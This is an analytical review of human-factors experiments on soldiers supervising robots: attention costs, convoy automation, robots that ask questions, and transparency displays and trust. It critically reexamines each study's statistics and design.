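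Splitting one long look into two short ones works because the events last longer than the four seconds each interruption adds for reorienting. If the soldier needed four seconds to reorient each way, they would miss 20% of events with one long look and 23% with two short ones. Short looks are therefore better when events last longer and the soldier can switch attention quickly. They also suit robot tasks that are easy to pause, since a soldier who stops halfway through drawing a route may have to start again.

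These figures overstate how much a soldier would notice. They count an event as seen if the soldier is watching for even an instant of it, but a person usually needs longer than that to recognise a threat.

The soldier can also miss faults in the robot, as in the earlier example of two-second glances. If a fault shows on the screen for six seconds, one 10-second look a minute gives a (10 + 6)/60, or 27%, chance of seeing it. Two five-second looks raise the chance to 22/60, or 37%. A soldier who gives the robot as much attention as the formula requires would still miss most of these brief faults. The neglect-time model covers only the attention needed to keep the robot working, and checking whether it works correctly takes more.

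### Guarding a vehicle while running a convoy

Chen and Joyner (2009) studied gunners who also operated a robot, which is probably the closest combination to a rifleman with a robot. Wright and colleagues (2013) cite that study as evidence that some people handle two jobs better than others. Participants with good attention control did better on secondary tasks, and those with good spatial ability found more targets.

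The 2013 experiment also had participants do two similar tasks at once. Thirty volunteers from the Orlando area each played a vehicle commander in a simulated convoy with a drone and a ground robot. They kept the three vehicles the right distance apart and changed the route when a report or an obstacle required it. At the same time, they watched camera views from all sides of their own vehicle and clicked on any armed civilians or armed vehicles, which appeared among several hundred harmless people and objects.

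Each volunteer did three missions of 25 to 40 minutes. They managed the convoy by hand in one, and software called RoboLeader kept the vehicles apart in another. In the remaining mission, RoboLeader also suggested new routes, which the volunteer could accept or change. The researchers varied which mission came with which level of help, so practice shouldn't explain the differences.

| | By hand | Spacing automated | Spacing and routes automated |
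|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| False alarms per mission | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Situation awareness questions answered correctly | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, out of 100) | 69 | 55 | 47 |

Automating the convoy's spacing helped people find about a fifth more targets. Eye tracking showed that when people ran the convoy by hand, they looked at the camera views less often and for less time, which may explain the difference. This is good evidence that the robots took attention from the guarding task.

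Automating the routes as well made people feel less loaded but didn't help them find more targets, so a lower workload doesn't prove that the road is better guarded. This may be because spacing needed constant checking, while only a few events in each mission called for a new route. Or people may not have put their spare capacity to any particular use.

The differences in situation awareness were too small to distinguish from chance. Each mission had only five questions, so the scores were coarse, and automation may still have affected awareness.

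Averages also hide large differences between people. The researchers split the volunteers into two groups of 15 by a test of spatial orientation, the ability to imagine how a scene looks from another position. When running the convoy by hand, the stronger group answered 84% of the awareness questions correctly and the weaker group 57%. Automation brought the weaker group's awareness close to the stronger group's. On targets, the weaker group improved with each added level of automation, while the stronger group did best with only the spacing automated. Giving every supervisor the same level of automation may therefore hold some of them back.

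Even with the most help, the volunteers missed more than a third of the targets. The experiment can't show how many of those misses the robots caused, because nobody did the guarding task without them. The volunteers also did everything on one display. A soldier on foot has to look back and forth between a screen and the street, which probably makes switching between tasks slower.

The cordon-and-search experiments use the scene of the soldier at the road to test what happens when the soldier must also attend to the robot.

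### Does help lower the load or move it?

When a robot drives itself, its operator has less to do, but the squad as a whole gains less if another soldier then has to watch the robot more closely.

Stevenson (2025), in *Workload Distribution Across Varying Assistance Levels in Simulated Mission Drives*, tested this with 240 people in 40 teams of six. Each team crewed a simulated convoy of three cars, with a driver and a lookout in each. Everyone searched for targets such as particular vehicles or pedestrians. The lookouts also matched shapes on a tablet throughout, to simulate the constant monitoring in military work.

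Every team did four 16-minute drives: one without help, one with self-driving cars, one with a detection aid and one with both. The aid highlighted the current target on a tablet and sounded an alert, but only the lookout in the lead car had it. After each drive everyone rated their workload on a version of the NASA-TLX with two of its six scales replaced, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those from the RoboLeader experiment.

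With self-driving, the drivers' average rating for mental demand fell from 52 to 46, and for effort from 50 to 39. The lookouts' ratings barely changed. Mental demand stayed at 64, and effort went from 60 to 61.

In the experiment, automation made the drivers' job easier while the lookouts' workload ratings stayed flat, so the gap between the two jobs widened. Stevenson concludes that automation shifts more of the burden onto lookouts, but if the drivers' work had moved to them, their ratings should have risen.

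The designers hoped that drivers would use their freed attention to search for targets. However, the drivers' rating of how demanding it was to monitor their own performance fell from 58 to 39, which Stevenson takes as a sign that they became less involved in the search. That reading is plausible but uncertain, because the paper reports how hard the drivers felt they were working, not how many targets they found. It fits the RoboLeader result, in which the last step of automation made people more comfortable but did not help them watch any better.

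The detection aid didn't noticeably help the lookouts either. The published averages pool all three lookouts, so a modest benefit to the one who had the aid would be hard to see. That lookout also had to tap every target on the tablet to confirm it, with or without an alert, so the aid could remove only part of the work. Only three of the 240 people had served in the military, the road was straight, and the cars weren't under fire. Trained soldiers might divide the work differently, perhaps by having a driver who didn't have to steer search one side of the road.

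The US Army has tested an aid meant to bring about that kind of exchange. In *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, Mullins and Fiore (2025) studied 28 soldiers in two teams of 14. Each team had two crews of seven, each with a commander, three drivers and three gunners. Each crew ran one crewed vehicle and two robotic ones in a simulator. The drivers of the robotic vehicles placed points on a map, and the vehicles found their own way between the points.

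Each team fought ten simulated missions over five days. In half of them, an aid alerted crew members when it might help to switch tasks or start a rehearsed manoeuvre, and a tool let them hand tasks to each other. Someone driving a robot could, for example, stop and keep watch for another vehicle.

The researchers scored each soldier on what they call cognitive efficiency. They put team performance, which they measured by how long the mission took, and the soldier's own workload rating on a common scale and subtracted:

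$$E = z_{\text{performance}} - z_{\text{workload}}$$

Here $z$ is the distance from the average in standard deviations. A positive score means the team did better than expected from the soldier's workload. With the aid, the average score rose from −0.27 to −0.07 in one team and from −0.70 to 0.00 in the other.

The score doesn't show whether the aid lowered workload. $E$ would rise by 1 if missions became faster by one standard deviation and workload stayed the same, or if workload fell by one standard deviation and missions took as long as before. Mullins and Fiore don't report the two parts separately, so readers can't tell which happened, or whether one crew member's load fell while another's rose.

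They combine them because they think extra workload is acceptable if the team benefits from it. They give the example of a gunner whose target-recognition software makes the job no easier and the shooting no more accurate, but who no longer has to scan constantly and so can tell the others more about what is happening. This argument is fair for a crew whose only aim is to finish the mission, but less convincing for a soldier with a safety task, such as watching the rear, because a faster mission can hide something the soldier missed.

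Commanders seemed to gain less from the aid than drivers and gunners, perhaps because they had to judge each suggestion before passing it on. But there were only four commanders, and the difference between roles disappeared in an analysis that also let the benefit vary between the two teams. The team whose members knew each other less well gained more, though with only two teams, many other things could explain that difference.

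How the Army staffed these crews may be as informative as the scores. Each robotic vehicle had its own driver and its own gunner, even though it steered itself between points and its software highlighted targets. Perelman and colleagues describe the same arrangement. The neglect-time formula assumes that one person can do everything a robot needs, so it can never give less than one robot per person. But driving and shooting can both need attention at the same moment, so a single armed robot can occupy two people.

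### Directing robots that can search alone

If supervision takes this much attention, a squad might prefer to send robots out and leave them alone. An Australian experiment reported in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches with real robots. Two expert operators each ran three pairs of half-hour search missions, with three or four ground robots at a time. The outdoor course had 16 hidden objects, including ropes, helmets and a dummy survivor. In one mission of each pair, the operator could direct or steer the robots. In the other, the robots chose where to go, and the operator only checked the pictures of objects they reported.

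The directed robots found 90 of 96 objects and the undirected ones found 81. Most of the difference came from one pair of missions, in which the undirected robots couldn't get past an obstacle that had left a narrow passage. They found seven objects, while the directed robots found 14. The results in the other pairs were much closer, and in one pair the robots found all 16 objects both times.

Human attention therefore mattered a great deal on one occasion and rather little on most others. This fits poorly with the neglect-time model, in which the need for attention is spread evenly over time. It also creates a difficulty for a supervisor with another task, who can't know in advance when attention will matter.

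The operators steered the robots by hand for only about two minutes per mission. Robinson and colleagues give this share of the time as 7.6% in one place and 1.25% in another, but both figures are small. For most of the mission, the robots drove themselves on tasks that the operator had set. Steering time is a poor measure of attention, though, because both operators rated mental demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher when they directed the robots than when they only checked pictures.

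Directing the robots also seems to have slowed the checking. After a robot detected an object, operators took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at the picture when they were directing the robots, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they were only checking. They then took another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, compared with 31 seconds. This suggests that directing took attention away from checking, but the order of the missions weakens the comparison. Each operator did the directed mission first and then the undirected one on the same course, so they may have checked faster the second time because they had already seen where things were.

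Both operators had done about 100 runs and had no task besides running the robots. A soldier guarding a road would probably have less attention to give and less experience of when to intervene. Even in the undirected missions, a safety observer with an emergency stop followed each robot, so three robots still occupied four people.

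## What happens to a soldier's own task when the robot asks questions?

The operators in the Australian experiment could leave a picture waiting while they dealt with a robot. A robot's question usually needs a quicker answer, and it comes when the robot lacks information, whether or not the soldier has time. Two laboratory experiments used the scene of the soldier at the road to study the effect of such questions. The questions seem to have made participants slightly worse at watching the road, and heavy traffic probably had a larger effect.

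A robot can "push" information to a person, for example by reporting that a room is empty, or "pull" information by asking questions. Wright and colleagues summarise the case for two-way communication. It should be more accurate and less demanding than one-way reports because whoever is unsure can ask instead of guessing, and earlier studies found that robots do their jobs better when they can get information from people. If a robot mistakes a shopkeeper with a broom for a gunman, one answer from the soldier could prevent a disaster. But exchanging information takes time and effort, which researchers on human teams call communication overhead.

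### Checking the robot's judgment of passers-by

Wright and colleagues recruited 45 people through the University of Central Florida and excluded 13, mostly because of equipment faults and failed color-vision tests. The remaining 32 were aged 18 to 26. None of the tasks required military training. The simulated robot searched the building and chased away intruders, and the participant warned it when someone approached the entrance.

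Participants watched a road on the left monitor and used a row of buttons below the view to report people, armed people, one suspicious type of truck, and vehicles that stopped in the area. Each person or vehicle took about ten seconds to cross and stayed in clear view for at least six. The right monitor showed information from the robot. One panel showed the robot's goal and priority, and a second panel below it showed the robot's estimate of the participant's goal and priority.

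When a person entered the area, the robot judged whether they were dangerous and whether they were passing through or trying to get into the building. It then asked the participant, in a message on the right monitor, whether it had judged correctly. If the participant answered no, the window listed three other descriptions, always including the correct one. The exchange ended there for 15 participants. For the other 17, the robot then displayed whether it agreed with their answer, so they had to look back at the window.

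Everyone did one run in light traffic and one in heavy traffic, and the researchers varied the order. A new person or vehicle appeared about every ten seconds in light traffic and about every five seconds in heavy traffic.

| | Robot replies, light traffic | Robot replies, heavy traffic | No reply, light traffic | No reply, heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to the robot that were correct | 68.4% | 67.4% | 69.1% | 63.9% |
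| Time to answer the robot | 3.6 s | 4.0 s | 3.6 s | 3.6 s |
| Dangerous people correctly identified | 88.2% | 77.0% | 92.8% | 86.1% |
| Time to identify a dangerous person | 4.0 s | 6.0 s | 4.2 s | 4.0 s |
| Suspicious trucks correctly identified | 88.2% | 84.1% | 85.3% | 82.3% |
| False reports of stopped vehicles | 9.8% | 40.2% | 7.8% | 36.5% |

The accuracy of the answers didn't change detectably with traffic, but it was scored only on the questions people answered. Someone who ignored half of the robot's questions could still have scored 100%, so the score alone doesn't show that people put those questions ahead of the road.

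Heavy traffic did hurt the participants' own task. With the robot that replied, they identified 11 percentage points fewer of the dangerous people and took two seconds longer over each one. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers nearly three metres in that time. With the robot that didn't reply, the drop was about seven points and people were no slower. (The report's text gives a fall from 90.4% to 81.3% for this second group, but those figures are the averages for all 32 participants.)

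The harm also depended on how much checking a target needed. Participants could recognise a suspicious truck at a glance, because only one type and colour counted as suspicious. They had to check a person several times, because the person might be carrying a weapon or might turn towards the building. This may be why the reply mattered more for people than for trucks, since looking away to read it could interrupt these checks.

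For the robot that replied, in heavy traffic, the report gives two figures for the share of all people, armed or not, that participants identified. One is 49.4% and the other, which covers only 14 of the 17 participants, is 60.0%. If the other three identified nobody, the average for the whole group is 14 × 60.0/17, or 49.4%, which probably explains the difference. The group scored 67.9% in light traffic, which means much of the apparent drop depends on those three participants, who may have decided that harmless passers-by weren't worth reporting. Wright and colleagues call 49.4% no better than chance. That seems wrong, because participants could press any of several buttons or none, so guessing should have scored well below half.

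### How far to trust the difference between the robots

The experiment was small for what it was trying to detect. Statistical power is the probability that a test will pick up a real difference, and for many of the comparisons it was below 0.3. Wright and colleagues therefore relied on effect sizes, which express a difference in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{SD}$$

Here $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the two averages. The researchers treated a $d$ above 0.5 as worth reporting even when the difference failed the usual significance test. But in groups of 15 and 17, a difference that large would occur about one time in six even if the reply had no effect. In heavy traffic, the two groups identified 86.1% and 77.0% of the dangerous people, a difference with a $d$ of only 0.44.

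The two-second delay is better evidence, with a $d$ of 0.85. Chance alone would produce a gap that size in about one comparison in 45. But the researchers made dozens of comparisons, so one or two such results would be expected by chance. The effect of traffic on identifying dangerous people is firmer because it comes from comparing each person with themselves, and it would arise by chance about once in 500 times.

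### Was it the questions or the traffic?

Heavy traffic alone could explain the whole drop. Participants had twice as much to classify and might have missed just as many dangerous people with the right monitor switched off. Wright and colleagues can't rule this out, because everyone in their experiment had to answer questions. They also can't separate the effects of traffic and questions by comparing light and heavy traffic. The robot asked a question when a person entered the area, so heavier traffic probably brought more questions.

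Some of their results point to traffic. False reports of stopped vehicles rose about as much with both robots, so the reply can't have caused the increase. The researchers conclude that how much work people had to do in a fixed time mattered more than the style of communication.

*Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming* (Lakhmani, 2019) reports an earlier experiment at the same university that provides the missing comparison, because it switched the robot's questions on and off while keeping the number of targets at 28 in every run. The road, building and pair of screens were very similar. Lakhmani analysed data from 40 civilians aged 18 to 43, who each worked with four versions of the robot in varying order, for about six minutes per version.

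Two of the robots only displayed information. The other two also asked the participant, "What is your current priority?", and offered a choice between the flow of information and the robot's safety. In each pair, one robot had a simple display of its own goal, reasoning and expected outcome, and the other had the extra panel with its interpretation of the participant's goal, reasoning and expected outcome.

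When the robot asked questions, people correctly identified an average of 26.49 targets out of 28, compared with 26.94 when it didn't. They missed an average of 1.15 targets instead of 0.84, where a miss meant pressing no button within six seconds. Both differences were statistically significant. Traffic was the same in every condition, and each person was tested both with and without the questions, so neither traffic nor differences between people can explain the results. Answering the robot was therefore a separate task that made people worse at identifying targets, even on a fairly quiet road.

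The increase in missed targets was small. An extra 0.31 misses in six minutes is about three an hour when a target appears every 13 seconds. Those misses might do no harm if the targets are delivery vans, but a single unreported gunman could get someone killed.

Participants pressed the wrong button about as often with questions as without, so they seem to have understood the targets and run out of time. Reaction times didn't change either, but the questions may still have slowed some participants. The measure included only correct responses, and a response that took too long counted as a miss, so a long enough delay would have added to the misses without affecting the reaction times.

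The averages also conceal a difference between the displays:

| | Correct, no questions | Correct, questions | Missed, no questions | Missed, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple display | 27.30 | 26.28 | 0.58 | 1.25 |
| Display with extra panel | 26.58 | 26.70 | 1.10 | 1.05 |

With the simple display, people made about one fewer correct identification per run when the robot asked questions, and roughly twice as many misses. With the extra panel, questions did no measurable harm, but even without them people did worse than with the simple display. Lakhmani suggests that the panel took up time or attention, which cancelled the advantage of a robot that asked nothing. That doesn't fully explain why adding questions then did no further harm. Possibly the panel already showed the robot's estimate of the participant's priority, so people could read an answer off it. The result could also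 be due to chance, since the interaction between questions and display only just reached significance for correct identifications and didn't reach it for misses.

### Why a question might cost more on a busy road

Neither experiment included heavy traffic without questions, so it isn't clear whether heavy traffic and questions make each other's effects worse. Simple arithmetic suggests they might. Suppose each arrival on the road takes four seconds to classify, each question takes four seconds to answer, and a third of the arrivals are people who prompt a question. In light traffic, with six arrivals a minute, classifying takes 24 seconds and answering takes eight. The participant is busy for 32 seconds of each minute and can usually answer a question between arrivals.

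In heavy traffic, the road alone takes 48 seconds of each minute, which is tiring but possible. Four questions add 16 seconds, making 64 seconds of work per minute, so the participant has to drop or hurry something. If the robot also replies and each reply takes two seconds to read, the total is 72 seconds.

These numbers are invented, and real people don't work through tasks in such a strict queue. The response times that Wright and colleagues measured also include the time before the participant noticed anything. But the example shows how a question that barely interferes with the soldier's task on a quiet road could cause misses on a busy one. It also fits some of their findings. In heavy traffic, but not in light traffic, people whose robot replied were slower than the other group to answer the robot and to identify dangerous people. They were slower to identify people in general in light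 traffic too, which the example doesn't explain. In most conditions, participants' wrong answers to the robot came faster than their right ones, which the researchers take as a sign that people who felt short of time guessed.

A better test would give the same people four runs, one for each combination of light or heavy traffic and questions on or off. If questions lowered accuracy by two points in light traffic and eight in heavy traffic, a squad could reasonably let its robot ask questions on quiet roads and silence it on busy ones. If the drop were the same in both, the questions would matter no more in heavy traffic than in light traffic.

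The effect on the soldier's own task probably also depends on what the robot asks about. Lakhmani's robot asked about the participant's priorities, which took attention away from the road without helping the participant watch it. The robot in the later experiment asked about someone on the road, so its message could have alerted a participant who hadn't noticed that person. That might partly make up for the distraction, but Wright and colleagues couldn't measure this benefit because every run included questions.

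### People like robots that ask

Lakhmani's participants preferred the robots that asked questions, even though the questions made the participants miss more targets. On five-point scales, they rated these robots as more likeable (3.33 against 3.14), more intelligent (3.91 against 3.67) and more lifelike (2.87 against 2.67). The robots did the same work in all conditions, so the questions made them seem more intelligent without improving their searching. Lakhmani mentions a 2010 experiment by Cakmak and others with a similar result, in which people who taught a robot found it more intelligent and more enjoyable to teach when it asked them questions.

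He sees an advantage in this, since people may be more willing to answer a robot they like and to go along with one they think is intelligent. For a supervisor, going along with the robot could be a drawback, because it is only sensible when the robot is right, and a habit of asking questions is little evidence of that. However, the participants' trust ratings didn't rise along with their other ratings.

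Preferences for a style of communication may also vary between cultures. Wright and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Rau and others in which Chinese participants trusted a robot more and followed its suggestions more readily when it made them indirectly. German participants were less likely to follow indirect suggestions than direct ones.

People also seem not to notice how much the questions interfere with their own task. In Lakhmani's experiment, ratings on the NASA-TLX workload scale were about the same with and without questions. In the later experiment, overall ratings didn't differ between the two robots or between light and heavy traffic, even though heavy traffic clearly made people miss more. If a trainer had asked these participants afterwards whether the robot had distracted them, they would probably have said no.

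In the eye-tracking data, however, people whose robot replied had longer blinks, averaging 0.44 to 0.47 seconds compared with 0.27 to 0.29 for the other group. Wright and colleagues interpret this as a higher workload, and suggest that the extra work felt lighter because people could tell from the replies how they were doing. Both the interpretation and the explanation are uncertain. Drowsy people also blink for longer, and the two groups were made up of different people, who may have blinked differently from the start. Blink length barely changed when the traffic doubled, which is strange if it measures workload. Pupil size is a little more convincing, because people whose robot replied had slightly larger pupils in heavy traffic than they did in lighter traffic.

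Answering the robot's questions didn't improve situation awareness. Lakhmani stopped each run five times to test participants on the robot, the road and what would happen next, and they answered about 67% of the test questions correctly whether or not the robot had been asking them questions. The robot also asked one of the test questions, about the participant's current priority, but practice at answering it made no visible difference to the overall score.

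### Asking less, and at better moments

The simplest way to reduce the disruption to the soldier's own task is for the robot to ask fewer questions. *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah, 2020) notes that too much communication can make a team perform worse, and presents a method for a robot to decide whether and when to communicate. In an invented example, a robot sees 40 people in an hour, and each question takes four seconds of the soldier's time. Asking about everyone takes 160 seconds. If the robot is confident about 34 of them and asks only about the other six, the questions take 24 seconds. But the soldier never hears about the people whom the robot misjudges with confidence, so asking fewer questions is only safe if the robot's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

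A robot also has to allow for wrong answers. In the experiment by Wright and colleagues, people answered correctly only about two times in three. If a robot judged passers-by correctly 80% of the time on its own, adopting every answer would make it less accurate. It could instead weigh each answer against its own evidence. It would then sometimes have good reason to disagree with the soldier, but it doesn't have to display a reply every time. When a reply only confirms agreement, the soldier has to look at the screen for information they don't need to act on.

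Wright and colleagues conclude that designers can let a robot have the final say "with little concern", although they note that this takes extra time and suits tasks where timing isn't crucial. Timing can be crucial when guarding a road, so "little concern" seems too relaxed for this use. The participants who took six seconds to identify a dangerous person were working with the robot that had the final say.

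Letting people postpone their answers could also help. In the 2003 experiment by Fong and others, some participants finished their own task before answering the robot. A soldier could do the same if the question stayed on the screen and the robot had something safe to do while it waited. This works for a question about which room to search next, but not for one about a man already at the door, because the man will be inside by the time the soldier answers.

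Lakhmani thinks spoken answers might remove the problem altogether, since a participant could talk while looking at the road. He also proposes putting the question closer to the buttons for the road, or on a tablet. He tested none of these ideas. Speech would help less if the question were about something only the robot's camera could see, because the soldier would still have to look at the picture before answering.

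Both experiments may also understate how long a careful answer takes. Wright and colleagues' participants knew no one would get hurt, and their answers never changed what the robot did. A soldier whose answer could send an armed robot towards a bystander would have good reason to look twice, which would leave less time for watching the road.

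## Does it help when the robot explains itself?

An explanation doesn't need an answer the way a question does, so a soldier can leave it until the road is quiet. In experiments, explanations helped people understand what a robot was doing, and the benefit was clearest when people had to accept or reject a plan. It's less certain that explanations help a soldier who only glances at the robot. Once people had seen a robot make a mistake, more detail about its reasoning did little to increase their trust.

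A robot's transparency is how well its display lets a person understand its aims, reasoning, plans and likely results. Researchers usually vary it by adding information to a screen or to the robot's speech, so most experiments on transparency also change how much people have to take in.

### Three levels of explanation

The Army's experiments use the SAT model from *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014). The model sorts what a robot can tell a person into three levels, which follow Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The messages below are invented examples from a supply cart.

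| Level | What the robot displays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goal and planned action | Leaving the track. Going round the wood to the rally point. |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | The enemy may shell the track. The wood gives cover. |
| 3 | What it expects to happen and how uncertain that is | Arriving in 14 minutes instead of 9, with 35% battery. Shelling report may be out of date. |

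With only the level 1 message, the soldier knows that the cart left the track on purpose, but not whether there was a good reason. The level 2 message gives the reason. A soldier who knows that the squad captured the enemy's mortar that morning can then send the cart back to the track. The squad learns from the level 3 message that its ammunition will be five minutes late.

Each level in Endsley's account builds on the one below, but Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate kinds of information. They suggest that someone in a hurry may need only the robot's planned action and its likely result.

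They also expect more information to increase workload, because people have more to read. They don't expect the extra information to increase trust, because an explanation can reveal that a robot is unreliable.

Uncertainty is the hardest part to display, because people misjudge probabilities close to 0 or 100%. A rise in reliability from 95% to 99% looks small, but it cuts errors from one in 20 to one in 100. Chen and colleagues suggest ranges or graphics instead of bare numbers. For military use, they also recommend presenting the chance of success rather than failure, since people take more risks when they think in terms of losses. That advice may suit a commander choosing a plan, but it seems doubtful for a soldier supervising a robot, who can judge how much to check more directly from "wrong about one person in 20" than from "95% accurate".

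### What people learned from the displays

Boyce and colleagues ran the first experiment on the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated ground robot, with 45 college students. The robot was an icon that moved along a fixed route on a map. The students only had to monitor it and answer questions about it.

Three groups of 15 used different displays. The first group saw the current state of the robot's battery, mechanical parts, communications and perception, each coloured green, yellow or red. The second group also saw zones that could help or harm the robot, such as an area the enemy might shell. The third group saw all of this plus a forecast of the robot's state at the end of the route and an indication of how certain each zone was.

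| | Status only | Status and zones | Status, zones and predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are green? | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| When did the status last change? | 60% | 63% | 64% |
| Why were the resources reduced? | 31% | 86% | 79% |
| Trust before the task (11 to 77) | 54.6 | 57.2 | 61.5 |
| Trust after the task | 52.7 | 60.7 | 60.1 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, out of 100) | 38.1 | 37.2 | 41.4 |

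The percentages are average scores for correct answers. The largest gap, on why the robot's resources fell, is weak evidence that explanations help, because the answer depended on zones that the status-only group never saw. For those students, the correct answer was "I don't know". The researchers decided that this was unfair to that group and left the question out when they compared all three groups.

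On the four questions that Boyce and colleagues kept, the groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76%. The groups' patterns of scores differed in a combined test (p = 0.014), but no difference between any two groups was statistically significant. Boyce and colleagues still count this as partial support for awareness rising with transparency. That seems generous, because the group with the most information had the lowest average. A separate comparison of the two groups that saw the zones gave no evidence that predictions improved awareness (p = 0.978).

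The trust results are almost as weak. Trust rose by about 3.5 points in the group with zones and fell slightly in the other two. Chance alone would produce differences this large between the groups' changes about once in 22 times (p = 0.045), but again no comparison between individual groups was statistically significant, and another trust questionnaire showed no such effect. On a questionnaire given only after the task, the status-only group trusted the robot less than the others did. But that group had also given lower ratings on the other questionnaires before the task began, so the display may not be the cause.

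Workload didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. Ratings varied so much within each group that the data are consistent with any effect of the fullest display on workload, from a drop of about 10 points to a rise of about 16.

The students' comments on the display are more informative. In the group with predictions, 12 of the 15 named the current status icons as useful, and nobody named the predictions or the signs of uncertainty. They must have looked at the zones, because they answered hazard questions about as well as the group that had zones without predictions, but they may have ignored the predictions and the signs of uncertainty. Boyce and colleagues say their results serve better as a pilot study, mainly because the groups were so small.

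The next experiments supported the predictions better. In *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member*, Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2016) tested four displays while a simulated squad and its robot followed a route with obstacles. Participants trusted the robot most and kept track of the situation best when the display combined the robot's plans, reasons and predictions. Their workload didn't differ between displays.

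Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017), in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, then had 60 participants look for threats in a virtual environment while monitoring the robot, which is closer to the position of the soldier at the road. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of the Army's work, describes the displays. All showed the robot's surroundings, goal and resources, and its estimate of what the squad was doing. Three added the main reason for its current action, such as saving time or resources. Two of these also showed the robot's predicted resource use and arrival time, and one of the two marked how uncertain its information was.

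Each participant used all four displays in varying order, so differences between people had less influence than in the 2015 experiment. Participants forecast the robot's future state and understood its reasons better when the display included predictions than when it showed only the robot's plan and motive. They also trusted the robot more. Adding signs of uncertainty did not measurably improve awareness, and trust fell slightly but not significantly.

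The better forecasts are partly to be expected, since participants who saw the predicted arrival time could read the answer off the screen. The improvement in understanding is more interesting because the display without predictions already showed the robot's motive. Perhaps the predictions made that motive easier to grasp. If the display lists "resources" as the reason for a cart's detour, the detour makes more sense to a soldier who can also see that the battery would run out on the direct route. The effect was modest, though, with the choice of display explaining about 6% of the variation in understanding.

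The unchanged workload ratings are also more convincing than in the 2015 experiment, because each person rated all four displays. But they don't show that the fuller displays had no drawbacks. Participants did more "cognitive processing" with these displays, according to the 2017 abstract, and the number of threats they found isn't among the measures it lists. In Lakhmani's experiment on the robot that asks questions, an extra panel of information seemed to draw attention from the road even when the robot asked nothing. A supervisor with a fuller display could therefore understand the robot better and feel no busier, but still miss more on the road.

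### After the robot makes a mistake

Most earlier experiments on transparency used robots that never made mistakes. In *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020) had people watch soldiers and a robot move through a simulated training course. The soldiers always responded correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misinterpreted them and responded incorrectly.

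According to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), people who saw the robot make an error trusted it less and rated it less reliable, likeable, intelligent and safe than people who saw no errors. Their ratings were lower whether or not the robot shared its underlying reasoning. If it made no more errors, their ratings of its reliability slowly recovered, but they remained less confident in those ratings until the end of the study. The laboratory's account doesn't give the size of these effects.

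In both conditions, the robot explained what it was doing, why, and what it expected to happen. The fuller condition added the logic behind its decisions. The experiment therefore can't show how people would have reacted to an error from a robot that explained nothing.

Losing some trust after an error is also sensible. Suppose an observer begins by thinking every level of reliability equally likely. If the robot then handles $s$ out of $n$ similar events correctly, the observer's best estimate of the chance that it handles the next one correctly is

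$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

The estimate is 11/12, or 92%, after ten correct responses out of ten, and 10/12, or 83%, if one of the ten was an error. If the robot then gets 20 more events right, the lower estimate rises to 30/32, or 94%, while an observer who never saw an error has reached 97%. The gap is smaller but remains, and the observer who saw the error also has a less certain estimate. The laboratory describes a similar pattern, so the participants may have been learning from experience in a reasonable way. Without the numbers, it isn't possible to tell whether they overreacted.

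People seem to judge some errors more severely than others. In *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, Holder, Huang and colleagues write that users are very harsh on a system that labels a flagpole as a person, because no human would make that mistake. They think users are holding the machine to human standards. But an odd mistake also gives people a good reason for caution. It shows that different things are difficult for the robot than for people, so they can't predict its next failure from their own sense of what is hard.

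An explanation could be more useful after an error if the soldier learned from it which situations to worry about. If a cart drives into a flooded ditch because its sensors can't measure the depth of water, the soldier should watch it closely near water but can leave it alone on a dry road. In the 2020 experiment, sharing more of the robot's reasoning raised trust only in how it collected and filtered information, so the effect of explanations may differ between the robot's functions.

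### Choosing a plan and watching a robot

Explanations have helped most when people had to judge a proposal. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016) reports an experiment in which participants managed several kinds of uncrewed vehicles with the help of a software planner. According to the 2018 review, people performed better and trusted the planner more when it explained more, and their workload didn't rise. Across the Army's planning experiments, fuller explanations helped people accept the right plans and reject the wrong ones.

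Both abilities matter. If a planner is right with probability $p$, and a person accepts a share $h$ of its right plans and rejects a share $r$ of its wrong ones, the share of proposals that the person judges correctly is

$$A = ph + (1-p)r$$

Suppose the planner is right 80% of the time. A person who accepts every plan is then right 80% of the time. If explanations lead the person to accept 95% of the right plans and reject 60% of the wrong ones, that figure rises to 88%. But if the explanations also make the person so suspicious that they accept only 80% of the right plans, it falls to 76%, which is worse than accepting everything. Chen and colleagues note that a person who correctly distrusts the planner can still replace its plan with another bad one.

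Explanations work well here partly because the operator may have information that the planner lacks. The review gives the example of a planner that allows for three constraints when one no longer matters. An operator who sees the list can tell the planner to ignore that constraint. The captured mortar described earlier is a similar case.

A moving robot keeps going while the soldier watching it reads its explanation, whereas a plan can usually wait. Most of the time the soldier also has no decision for the explanation to improve. Participants in the 2015 and 2020 experiments watched a robot they couldn't stop or redirect, so explanations could change only what they knew and thought about the robot.

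Reading also takes time. At four words a second, the cart's level 1 message takes about three seconds and all three messages take nearly ten. A soldier who looks at the screen for two seconds might not finish even the shortest. Icons and colours are quicker to read, and the researchers built a panel of icons for the Squad Member that people could read at a glance. There is some evidence that simple signals help busy people. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Rovira and others in which colours showed how reliable the information behind a scheduling aid was. When the work became demanding, performance dropped less among people who had the colours than among people who had the aid alone.

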